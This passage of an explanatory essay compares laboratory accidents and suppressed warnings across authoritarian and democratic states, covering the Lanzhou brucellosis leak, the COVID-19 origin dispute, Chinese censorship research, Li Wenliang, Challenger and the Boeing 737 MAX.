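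Some of the 10,528 people who tested positive may have caught *Brucella* elsewhere, since antibodies show only that someone has been exposed to the bacteria. The provincial notice gives a rate of 2.24% in 2018 among people in the same part of the city whose work exposed them to the disease. Even at that rate, about 1,500 of the 68,571 people tested would have been positive without a leak, which leaves about 9,000 positive results unexplained. Genetic evidence might identify the source of more infections, but *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that the authorities had not published which vaccine strain escaped.

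The penalties were light. Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory* reports that eight company executives received warnings or other discipline, including removal from their posts. The company set aside 80 million yuan ($12.2 million) for victims, and the first 3,244 to sign agreements got about 7,450 yuan each. Some residents complained that unnamed experts had classed them as unharmed despite their symptoms.

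China had warnings before the Lanzhou outbreak and another outbreak after it. In 2017, 51 animal health workers in the same province tested positive after exposure to a *Brucella* vaccine. In December 2020, 61 of the 140 employees of a vaccine company in Chongqing tested positive. Workers there had been opening containers of live bacteria without protective covers, according to *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine*.

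*What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* cites a 1987 report of a similar accident in Gerona, Spain, where the ventilation at a vaccine plant failed and 28 workers became infected. That outbreak did not spread beyond the workforce. Since this kind of equipment failure can also happen in democracies, the clearest evidence against the Chinese authorities is the nine months between their reassuring notice and the first realistic count.

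### Accidents in other countries

| Accident | Regime | What went wrong | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, Britain, 1978 | Democracy | Smallpox virus escaped from a university laboratory by an unproven route | Two infections, one death | Critical official inquiry; court acquitted the university |
| Singapore, 2003 | Authoritarian, rich | A student's West Nile virus samples also contained the SARS virus | One infection | International panel reported within weeks |
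| Taiwan, 2003 | Democracy | A military scientist cleaned up leaking SARS waste without proper protection | One infection | WHO investigated and found many safety violations |
| Pirbright, Britain, 2007 | Democracy | Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a damaged drain | 278 infected animals; losses of about £200 million | Official reports within five weeks |
| CDC, Atlanta, 2014 | Democracy | Staff sent live anthrax to less protected laboratories | Dozens possibly exposed, none ill | Public report within a month |
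| Dugway, Utah, 2015 | Democracy | An army laboratory shipped live anthrax for about a decade | None ill | Army inquiry held managers responsible |

In 2003, a student in authoritarian Singapore and a scientist in democratic Taiwan caught SARS in laboratories. Both laboratories kept poor records. The student had too little training for biosafety level 3 work, while staff in Taiwan worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. Neither patient infected anyone else, though the scientist had flown to a conference in Singapore. These accidents give no reason to think that regime type mattered.

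British officials ignored warnings too. Janet Parker, the last person known to have died of smallpox, was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above the Birmingham laboratory. Another photographer in the same building had caught smallpox in 1966. Government advisers had inspected the laboratory twice and allowed the work to continue, although its facilities fell short of the required standard. At Pirbright, people on the site knew the drains were damaged, but nobody had repaired them. The ministry that licensed the site also paid for much of its research, which gave it a conflict of interest.

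The American accidents closely resembled the one in Beijing. In each case, researchers believed they had killed a dangerous microbe and sent it to people with less protection. A British government laboratory made the same mistake with anthrax in 2012. The Dugway error lasted for years despite a free press because nobody outside the laboratories knew to ask about it. It was discovered only when a private company found live bacteria in a sample. The Pentagon then announced the problem within days and kept raising its published count of affected laboratories.

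Laboratory disasters in democracies have also killed people outside the laboratory. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California distributed polio vaccine that contained live virus, which left 164 people with severe paralysis and killed ten. The government withdrew the vaccine within two weeks. But Dhawan and colleagues describe a report, unseen by health authorities and the public at the time, that linked another American manufacturer, Wyeth, to 37 polio cases.

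### Why careful countries look dangerous

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, 238 of them in the United States and 11 in China. They also found 16 escapes, including seven in the United States, two in China and two in Britain.

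A single *Salmonella* outbreak accounts for 109 of the American infections. The patients were mostly students and laboratory employees in 38 states, and a country with weaker disease surveillance might never have linked their cases.

China's figure is too low. The 61 people who tested positive in Chongqing outnumber all the infections the review found in China over more than two decades. The review also lists only two laboratory workers with SARS, although investigators in Beijing identified four.

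Such reviews can miss many infections, even in a democracy. Blacksell and colleagues found three in Canada over almost 22 years. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in six years, based on reports that licensed laboratories must file. At that rate, Canada would have had about 33 over the longer period, 11 times as many as the review found.

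Many countries have no reporting requirements, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023). Where reporting is voluntary, a laboratory that admits an accident risks its reputation and gains little. The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier review's period to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many.

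Measuring harm instead of counting incidents changes the ranking. Blacksell and colleagues count Lanzhou as one escape, but that escape led to 34 times as many positive tests as there were infections in the rest of their main count.

### Rules and their gaps

China tightened its rules after the Beijing escapes. In November 2004 the State Council issued a regulation that sorted microbes by danger, required official approval for work on the most dangerous ones, and made laboratories report infections. In October 2020, weeks after the Lanzhou figures became public, the legislature passed a Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021. It bans concealing or delaying reports of infectious disease. But it leaves announcements about major incidents to government bodies and forbids spreading "false" information, so a journalist who contradicts an official count could still be at risk.

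Enforcing such rules takes money and trained people. In a 2019 article, Yuan Zhiming, who ran the level 4 laboratory in Wuhan, wrote that several of China's high-level laboratories lacked funds for routine maintenance. He added that most had no specialist biosafety managers or engineers, so researchers did those jobs part-time.

In 2025 China revised its infectious diseases law and passed another law on public health emergencies. The revised law offers rewards for reporting suspected outbreaks and protects people whose warnings turn out to be wrong. It addresses one of the main reasons officials stay silent, but it will help only if local governments apply it even when a warning embarrasses them.

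American laboratories that hold microbes or toxins on a federal list of dangerous agents must report every release. They filed 639 reports between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. An analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes 79.3% of the incidents reported to Congress from 2009 to 2015 to human error, so better equipment alone would not prevent most of them.

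The federal list leaves large gaps. No single American agency oversees all high-containment laboratories, and privately funded work on unlisted microbes can escape federal checks almost entirely. In late 2022 a local inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty building and found an unlicensed laboratory inside, with samples labelled as dangerous pathogens. The CDC helps regulate research on dangerous pathogens while running laboratories of its own.

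British laboratories report accidents to the Health and Safety Executive, an inspectorate that does not run or fund them, but the public may still hear little about these accidents. The Guardian revealed the 2012 anthrax mistake only in December 2014, in an article on about 100 safety breaches at British laboratories.

### What can be said about rates

The United States publishes enough data to estimate a rough accident rate, but China publishes nothing comparable. In 2010, 10,639 people in the United States had approved access to listed microbes and toxins. Eleven infections in seven years is therefore about 1.5 a year for every 10,000 of these people, assuming that their number was fairly stable and that laboratories reported every infection.

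The number of escapes per laboratory is a poor basis for comparing the two countries. The United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, while Chinese officials said in 2021 that they had approved about 90. With seven American escapes and two Chinese ones, China's rate would be about four times as high. But the American laboratory count can include several laboratories in one building, and some of the escapes, including Lanzhou, did not come from level 3 research laboratories. Two recorded escapes are also too few to rule out a Chinese rate one-quarter of this estimate, which would erase the difference. Unreported escapes, however, could make the true Chinese rate higher.

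No country publishes its number of experiments, which would be an even better measure because a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus every day runs more risk than one that stores it in a freezer.

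## The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was by far the worst laboratory accident in history if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but it was not a laboratory accident if the virus came from an animal. Seven years after the first cases, researchers still cannot settle the question, largely because the Chinese government has withheld much of the evidence they need. Many people treat that secrecy as a sign of guilt, so it matters how much secrecy can prove.

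An advisory group of scientists examined four hypotheses in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025):

- The virus passed naturally from bats to people, either directly or through another animal.
- A researcher caught a natural virus while collecting samples or working in a laboratory.
- The virus reached Wuhan on imported frozen food.
- Scientists altered a virus in a laboratory, and it then escaped.

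The group found no evidence that frozen food brought the virus to Wuhan. It also found no evidence favouring deliberate alteration over natural evolution, though it accepted that biology alone cannot rule out alteration. The main dispute is therefore whether the virus came from an animal source or a laboratory accident.

### Evidence for an animal source

The Huanan market in Wuhan sold seafood and live wild animals. Chinese officials identified 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019, and about a third of those whose movements they could trace had links to the market. The homes of patients with no known link to the market also clustered around it.

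Some of this pattern may come from how doctors looked for cases. The first official definition counted most patients as suspected cases only if three days of antibiotics had failed, but it waived that condition for patients with a link to the market. Doctors also missed mild cases. About 45% of the traced patients had not been to any market, so the virus was already spreading elsewhere in the city.

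Physical traces provide better evidence. In early 2020 Chinese teams took 923 samples from stalls, drains and equipment at the market, and 73 contained the virus. An international team later found that some of the positive swabs also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, fox-like animals that can catch the virus. WHO's advisers consider this the most compelling evidence of a possible jump from animals. But it does not prove the animals were infected, because a sick stallholder could have left the virus on the same surfaces.

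Geneticists have also found two early lineages of the virus, both present at the market. Some calculate that the virus probably entered the human population more than once, which is easier to explain with a supply of infected animals than with a single laboratory accident. But the lineages differ by only two genetic letters, so critics think one could have evolved from the other in people.

The biggest gap is that nobody has found an infected animal. Samples from 457 animals in and around the market all tested negative, whereas after SARS, 14 of 18 animals tested at a market in Guangdong were positive. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page that endorses a laboratory origin, argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. That argument would be strong if anyone had searched properly, but traders or officials had probably removed many of the animals before the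 sampling began. One later survey of 1,941 animals of the kinds sold for food included only 95 raccoon dogs, and most of the animals came from the wild rather than from the farms that supply markets.

### Evidence for a laboratory accident

The outbreak began in the same city as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. The closest known relatives of the virus come from bats in Yunnan province and Laos, more than 1,000 km away. This is one reason to suspect a laboratory leak, but the animal trade could also have brought the virus to Wuhan, because the Huanan market bought animals from farms in several southern provinces, including Yunnan.

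The institute had held a sample of one of those relatives, RaTG13, since 2013. Its genome matches 96.1% of the pandemic virus's genome, which leaves about 1,200 differences among some 30,000 genetic letters, far too many for RaTG13 to be the source. No public evidence shows that the institute had a closer match, but outsiders have not seen its records.

The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its outer protein that human enzymes can cut, which helps it enter cells. None of its known close relatives has one. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, an American group that worked with the Wuhan institute, sought a grant for a project that included putting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The funder rejected the application, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. More distant coronaviruses have acquired similar sites naturally, so the site is suggestive of engineering but not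 proof of it.

Safety is another concern, because the institute's researchers have worked with some bat coronaviruses at an enhanced version of biosafety level 2, below the level many experts would choose. Yuan Zhiming's 2019 complaints about money and staffing concerned China's high-level laboratories in general. The US State Department claimed in 2021 that several researchers at the institute had fallen ill in autumn 2019, but their symptoms also fitted ordinary seasonal illnesses. In 2023 American intelligence agencies reported that they had no direct evidence that an accident had happened there or that any Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the pandemic.

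A May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, became public only in June 2026. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, the laboratory's analysts concluded that the institute had everything necessary for an accidental release of a modified virus. They gave "equal weight" to a natural outbreak, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one. If that means the three were equally likely, the probability of a laboratory origin was two-thirds, but partly because the analysts divided it into two scenarios. The report also shows only that an accident was possible, since a laboratory can meet the same conditions for years without having one.

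### What official bodies have concluded

| Body | Date | Conclusion | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies | 2021 and 2023 | Natural origin most likely | Low in 2021 |
| FBI | 2023 | Laboratory accident most likely | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory accident most likely | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related origin more likely | Low |
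| BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service | 2020, reported in 2025 | Laboratory origin likely | 80% to 95% |
| French National Academy of Medicine | April 2025 | No firm conclusion | None |
| China's State Council Information Office | April 2025 | Infection arrived on frozen goods from abroad | None given |
| WHO's advisory group | June 2025 | Animal origin best supported; laboratory accident still possible | Inconclusive |

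Counting how many bodies favor each explanation would be misleading, because they share much of their evidence and American agencies use "low confidence" when their information is thin or fragmentary. The German figure comes from newspaper reports in March 2025. The German government told WHO that its own report was still in preparation, so outsiders cannot check the BND's reasoning.

The CIA had been undecided for years when its director, William Burns, asked analysts for a clear determination, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*. The agency now considers a lab leak more likely, but still finds both a lab leak and a natural origin plausible. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the change did not result from new intelligence. However, U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals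 plans for independent COVID origins study* quotes a January 2025 U.S. memo as saying that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments "because of new reporting". The agencies' names and reasons are redacted, so the public cannot tell which way they moved.

China's white paper offered no new evidence for the frozen-food theory. It declared the work on origins inside China finished, and WHO's advisers disagreed.

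Advisory group members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and the group saw no original raw data from any source. IPS (2025) quoted a critic who thought the report added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found. Even so, 23 of the 27 original members restated the report's conclusions in *COVID's origins* (2026), published in Nature that February.

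American officials have since expressed more certainty in public without publishing evidence to support it. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, released nearly 400 pages of records. Its announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treated the virus's "lab-leak origins" as fact. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has sued for such records, found that the announcement went beyond what the documents showed. In May, the CIA officer James Erdman told a Senate committee that managers had altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a laboratory leak. He acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and a CIA spokesperson called his testimony "dishonest political theater".

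The dispute over records continues. In a letter, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies and departments that had withheld parts of two documents on the virus's origin. Kamb (2026) reported in November that a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more. The United States also refused WHO's requests for the data behind US assessments, although a private group's lawsuit forced the release of some documents.

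### What China has withheld and published

WHO has asked China for three main kinds of information and has not received them:

- more than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from patients early in the pandemic;
- details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, including their numbers, their sources and any tests on the farms that supplied them;
- laboratory records from Wuhan, including staff health records, safety audits and descriptions of the research.

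Chinese scientists have nevertheless published a good deal. They released the first full genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, though some laboratories may have had it earlier. They released RaTG13's genome about two weeks later. They tested 43,850 stored samples of blood donated in Wuhan before the outbreak and found no antibodies to the virus. They also surveyed 4,270 bats and reported finding no close relative of the virus. Outsiders have not been able to check most of the negative results.

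In the most revealing delay, Chinese scientists swabbed the market in early 2020 but released important genetic data from the swabs only in 2023. Foreign researchers then used those data to show that raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals had been in the stalls, so the evidence China had held back made an animal origin more plausible.

### What secrecy can prove

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds of a laboratory accident after learning of concealment are:

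odds before × (chance of concealment after an accident ÷ chance of concealment after a natural outbreak)

Suppose a government would conceal data with probability 0.9 after a laboratory accident and 0.8 after a natural outbreak. Concealment then multiplies the odds of an accident by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who had put the chance of an accident at 20% (odds of 0.25) should raise it to 22% (odds of about 0.28), and someone who started at 50% should raise it to 53%.

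These probabilities are illustrative, but China's history suggests they should be close. In 2003, Chinese officials hid the scale of the SARS epidemic, which came from animals. The next year, they publicly linked new SARS cases to a Beijing laboratory within days. An outbreak at the Huanan market would also have been embarrassing, because Chinese law bans the sale of wild animals at such markets.

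Chinese leaders may not know how the pandemic began. The American agencies judged in 2021 that China's refusal to cooperate partly reflected uncertainty about where an investigation might lead. If officials are hiding records without knowing what the records would prove, they would be about equally likely to hide them whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. The multiplier would then be close to 1, so the secrecy would be almost no evidence either way.

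Openness would have been more informative than secrecy. With the same figures, the government would share its data with probability 0.1 after an accident and 0.2 after a natural outbreak, so sharing would halve the odds that the outbreak began with an accident, even before anyone read the data. Secrecy would also be stronger evidence of an accident if the government usually shared information. If it would hide an accident with probability 0.9 but a natural outbreak with probability only 0.3, secrecy would triple the odds of an accident and raise a starting estimate of 20% to 43%.

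China's refusals are not independent, since one order from Beijing to say nothing could explain all of them. Counting ten refusals as separate evidence, each with a multiplier of 1.125, would more than triple the odds and so overstate the evidence.

Specific acts can be much stronger evidence. Suppose investigators proved that a laboratory had destroyed its coronavirus researchers' health records before anyone outside suspected it. If the chance of that was 0.2 after an accident and 0.02 otherwise, the odds of an accident would rise tenfold, and an estimated probability of 20% would become 71%. Proof that someone had destroyed positive tests from a wildlife farm would instead support an animal origin. An act is strong evidence if it would make much more sense under one explanation than the other, which depends on who did it, when, and what they knew.

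China has withheld evidence about both its wildlife farms and its laboratories. Suspicion of the laboratories would be more reasonable if China had let foreign scientists inspect the farms and refused them only the laboratory records.

### Why the pandemic cannot go into an accident tally

WHO estimates that the pandemic killed at least 20 million people. Nobody has proved whether the virus came from a laboratory or from an animal. Counting the pandemic as a Chinese laboratory accident would make every other entry in a comparison of accidental deaths almost irrelevant, but recording no accident would assume that the virus came from an animal.

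Weighting the deaths by the probability of an accident does not solve the problem, because the comparison would then depend almost entirely on one disputed guess. A 1% chance would add 200,000 expected deaths to China's total, and a 20% chance would add four million. Even the lower figure is more than the Emergency Events Database recorded for all technological disasters worldwide from 2000 to 2021.

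The pandemic therefore cannot support the claim that authoritarian states have more laboratory accidents or that their accidents do more harm. Whatever the virus's origin, though, China withheld data that other countries needed, which supports the claim that authoritarian states hide information.

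## How silenced warnings lead to accidents

A warning prevents an accident only if someone notices the danger and reports it, a superior passes the report on, and somebody with enough authority acts. Other organisations with the same problem then need to hear about it. The warnings about Chernobyl's control rods reached the reactor's designers, who proposed a weak remedy and never explained it to the operators.

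People have reasons to stay silent in every country, but the reasons differ.

| Step | Authoritarian state | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| A worker reports the danger | Risks dismissal and sometimes arrest, with no independent union to help | Risks dismissal, with some legal protection and the option of going to a union, lawyer or reporter |
| A superior passes it on | Depends on superiors for promotion, and they may punish bad news | Also depends on superiors, but hiding a danger can lead to a lawsuit or public inquiry |
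| The top acts | Can act very quickly, but may never hear the warning | Often slower and open to lobbying, though opponents can make inaction costly |
| Others learn | Findings may stay secret | Findings usually become public, except in the armed forces and some companies |

Small differences at each step compound. If each of the first three steps succeeds 80% of the time, a warning has about a 51% chance of leading to action (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each succeeds 60% of the time, the chance is about 22%.

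Suppose reporters or courts would separately force action 30% of the time. The chance of action rises from 51% to 66% in the first organisation and from 22% to 45% in the second. These figures are invented, but they show that outside critics help most where the internal chain works badly. An authoritarian state may therefore lose more by silencing them than a well-run democracy would.

Some accidents happen even though everyone already knows about the danger. In 2004, managers at the Chenjiashan coal mine allegedly ordered miners back to work while a fire from the previous week was still burning, according to a press report cited in *Media Summary* (2004) by the CECC, a US government commission on China. An explosion then killed about 166 miners.

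### Why a dictator might allow some bad news

Dictators have good reasons to want honest reports, because an official who hides a dangerous mine or a new disease can cause trouble for the whole government. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin developed a theory about this in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). A dictator cannot watch every official, and a free press helps by exposing the lazy and corrupt ones. But it also shows citizens how badly the country is run, and lets them know that others have noticed, which makes a revolt easier to organise. The dictator should therefore allow a freer press if

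benefit of better officials > added risk of losing power × value of staying in power.

A ruler who relies on oil revenue gains less from competent officials and has more to lose in a revolt, so he is more likely to censor the media. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that the media were less free where oil was more plentiful, especially in non-democracies, even after they accounted for fixed differences between countries.

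*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) argues that modern dictators stay in power mainly by convincing the public that they are competent. Citizens cannot observe competence directly, so they judge it from living standards, propaganda and what informed people tell them through the media. An accident such as a reactor explosion threatens a dictator's reputation for competence because it is hard to explain away.

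A regime can compromise by letting reporters expose only junior officials. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, uses a formal model to show that this can give the regime many of the benefits of a free press without the risk of overthrow, provided it adjusts how much reporting it allows as social tension changes. This fits what happened after the Tianjin explosion, when a Chinese magazine could investigate a police chief's son but nobody could publicly ask whether national leaders were at fault. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, objects that such theories overlook how different kinds of criticism can threaten a regime's legitimacy in different ways. For example, an article about a bribed mine inspector is probably less threatening than one arguing that the government's own rules are unsafe.

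Reporters also fail to expose some accidents. Mine owners paid ten journalists 2.6 million yuan to ignore a 2008 accident in Hebei that killed 34 miners and a rescuer, according to China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes state-owned and large private companies that pay the media to drop bad news or pressure the state to censor it. The Party has also restricted economic journalism that it used to tolerate.

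### What subordinates keep from their superiors

These theories mostly concern what the ruler lets the public know. Lower officials also decide what to tell the ruler, and they have their own careers to protect.

In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) studied leaked emails from the propaganda department of one Chinese prefecture, a level of government below the province. Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 online complaints that were making people angry and passed 590 of them, or 42%, up to the province.

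The department was more likely to pass complaints about matters such as pollution and schools up to the province than accusations of wrongdoing by the prefecture's own government. It was also less likely to pass on accusations against a county if the county's officials had ties to the prefecture's leaders. The department rarely needed to lie because it could leave complaints out. Most of the complaints remained on websites the prefecture could not censor, so the province could have found them if it had looked.

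The emails come from one prefecture and mainly concern corruption, and officials may have passed on more by telephone. But an official who hides a bribe from the province would have much the same reason to hide an unsafe factory. Access to large amounts of data does not solve the problem if the people who select and summarise it have something to hide.

### Why harsher punishment can increase concealment

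Officials in democracies try to escape blame too. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that elected politicians often care more about avoiding blame than getting credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. An official in an authoritarian state mainly has to satisfy superiors, who may know only what that official reports.

Suppose an official learns of a fatal accident. Reporting it brings a penalty *R*. Hiding it brings a larger penalty *H*, but only if somebody exposes the cover-up, which happens with probability *q*. The official does better by hiding the accident if

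*q* × *H* < *R*.

Suppose an official who reports an accident loses two years' pay, while one who hides it loses ten if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 30%, hiding costs three years' pay on average, so the official is better off reporting. If the government doubles the penalty for a reported accident to four years' pay, hiding becomes the better choice. If it doubles both penalties, reporting remains better. To reduce concealment, the government has to punish it more severely relative to the accident itself or make exposure more likely, as a free press does.

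Harsher punishment can still save lives, because it also gives officials a reason to prevent accidents. A government that punishes officials more harshly may have fewer accidents but hear about a smaller share of them.

Thresholds create a similar temptation, as the Babao mine's false count of 29 deaths showed. Local officials in Hebei went much further and hid bodies to conceal the scale of an iron ore mine disaster, according to an official inquiry described in a 2023 news report listed by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

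### How Chinese newspapers cover mine disasters

In a preliminary working paper, *News Content in Government-Controlled Media*, Chen, Egorov and colleagues (2019) examined how newspapers cover accidents too big to hide. They collected 31,249 articles from 684 regional newspapers about 80 coal mine accidents between 2000 and 2018 that each killed at least 30 people.

The state owns all these newspapers. Regional governments directly manage the Party newspapers, and government offices subscribe to them. The others, mostly evening and metropolitan papers, have more editorial freedom and sell mainly to individuals. Chen and colleagues call these "independent", though they cannot criticise the central government either.

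The researchers measured how much more a newspaper wrote about an accident in its own province than about one elsewhere, and checked whether this difference depended on who owned the mine. "State-owned" means owned by the central government, and "private" covers everything else, including mines owned by local governments. The method controls for fixed differences between newspapers and between accidents, so a larger death toll at a state mine, for example, should not distort the result.

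Their main results cover accidents from 2007 onward. China introduced the 30-death threshold for central investigations that year, which made large accidents more politically sensitive. The table converts their estimates into the number of articles in the first week, relative to an accident in another province.

| Local accident | Party newspapers | "Independent" newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Private mine | 3.2 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
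| State-owned mine | 1.6 times as many | 1.8 times as many |

Party newspapers published about half as many articles about a local mine disaster if the mine was state-owned. Chen and colleagues think these papers were distracting readers with disasters that embarrassed the government less. Party papers did write more than independent papers about disasters at local private mines, which supports this explanation and is the clearest difference between the two kinds of newspaper. They also seem to have covered state-owned mines differently from independent papers, but the evidence for this is weaker and the difference could be due to chance. Before 2007, neither kind published fewer articles about local accidents at state-owned mines.

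Party and independent newspapers both reported basic facts, such as the death toll, that matched the official reports. The Party papers mainly left out the victims' families. They published about 63% fewer articles mentioning families when the local mine was state-owned, while the independent papers showed no such gap. Both kinds of newspaper published fewer articles naming the central government or senior leaders. Coverage of compensation did not clearly depend on ownership.

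Chen and colleagues also tried to show that accidents cause politicians to lose their jobs, but their results conflict. In the paper, an accident at a state-owned mine after 2007 raised the chance of a change in a province's leadership by 29 percentage points, though the evidence was weak, and accidents at other mines had no clear effect. In slides dated three days later, which looked separately at the deputy governors responsible for safety, the clear link was with accidents at mines that were not state-owned, and it was larger, at 37 points. The paper also records a leadership change in about 80% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with five-year terms unless it counted several posts together. Accidents may lead to dismissals, but this study is poor evidence that they do.

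According to the slides, censorship in China is highly decentralised and depends on local officials' political motives. If so, national leaders may have less control over what they learn from the press than Lorentzen's model assumes. The study cannot show how often newspapers suppress warnings before an accident, and it does not compare China with democracies, where a local paper may also soften its coverage of the town's biggest employer.

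### Jiang Yanyong and Li Wenliang

On 3 April 2003, China's health minister announced that Beijing had had 12 cases of SARS and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital in the city, knew of about 60 patients in another army hospital alone. He wrote to two television stations, but neither broadcast his letter. The American magazine Time then published his account. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339.

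The correction took 17 days, which is quick for any country, but the story came out only because a foreign magazine published it. In 2004 the authorities detained Jiang for about seven weeks after he asked the Party to reassess its 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square.

After SARS, China built an online system for hospitals to report dangerous infections directly to the national disease control centre. When an unknown pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the first hospital to raise the alarm told the district authorities instead.

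The early steps worked fairly well. National investigators found that the doctor Zhang Jixian reported three cases to the hospital on 27 December and that the city's disease control centre arranged tests the same day (Xinhua, 2020). Three days later, the city's health commission ordered hospitals to search for similar cases.

That afternoon Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a chat group of former classmates that seven people from the Huanan market had SARS. He attached a laboratory result and a short video of a lung scan. An hour later he corrected himself, writing that it was a coronavirus whose type was still unknown. He asked the group to warn their families but not to spread the news, though screenshots soon circulated.

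On 31 December the health commission announced 27 cases and said investigators had found no clear spread between people and no infected medical staff. Wuhan police relied partly on this announcement when they investigated people who had posted about SARS. On 3 January they summoned Li, a doctor, and had him sign a reprimand that included a threat of arrest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. The police had in effect used a mistaken official statement to dismiss his roughly correct warning as a rumour.

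Li went back to work. On 6 January he treated an 82-year-old eye patient who developed a fever the next day and later tested positive for the new virus. Li fell ill on 10 January, ten days before national officials publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people. He died on 7 February, aged 34. Nobody can say how much sooner officials would have confirmed the spread if the police had left doctors alone, since city officials already knew about the outbreak. But the police action gave other doctors in Wuhan an obvious reason to keep quiet.

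Li's death caused enormous public anger, and the government sent investigators the same day. On 19 March they reported that the reprimand was improper and that the officer who dealt with Li had signed it on behalf of an absent colleague. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand that night, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers.

The report did not explain why police were judging medical warnings at all. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) argues that the report avoided the central question and that the Party was claiming Li as its own. In an interview published with the report, the investigators stressed that Li was a Party member and accused "hostile forces" of presenting him as an opponent of the system. They also acknowledged that his messages had helped draw attention to the epidemic.

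According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Coronavirus* (2020), Wuhan's mayor told state television in January that he could release information only with authorisation from above, while Beijing directed criticism towards provincial officials and removed several of them. Local and central authorities may both have been partly responsible, but no independent inquiry has had the power to establish who was at fault.

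### The Challenger launch

Democracies have ignored warnings more precise than Li's. The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had stiffened in the cold, and one joint let hot gas escape.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, had warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed joint could destroy a shuttle. The night before Challenger's launch, he and his colleagues advised NASA in a conference call not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.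 The company then approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections.

The workers warned their superiors, who suppressed the warning, much as one would expect in an authoritarian state. Thiokol depended on NASA for a valuable contract, and NASA was under pressure to keep to an ambitious schedule.

The aftermath was different. President Reagan appointed a commission within a week, and four months later it published a report that described the conference call in detail. Boisjoly and another Thiokol engineer, Allan McDonald, contradicted their managers in testimony. Thiokol moved both men to lesser roles, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Shuttles did not fly again until 32 months after the accident.

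NASA was better at fixing the joint than at changing how its managers handled engineers' warnings. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. During the flight, engineers had asked for pictures of possible damage to its wing, but managers refused.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. A Boeing engineer asked about this weakness in a 2015 email. The company kept the design and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

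On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

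China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA waited until 13 March, after most other countries had acted. China had less to lose commercially and was in a trade dispute with the United States, but it made the right decision first. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, a conflict of interest similar to those in China's railway ministry and Japan's nuclear regulator.

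### What correction cost

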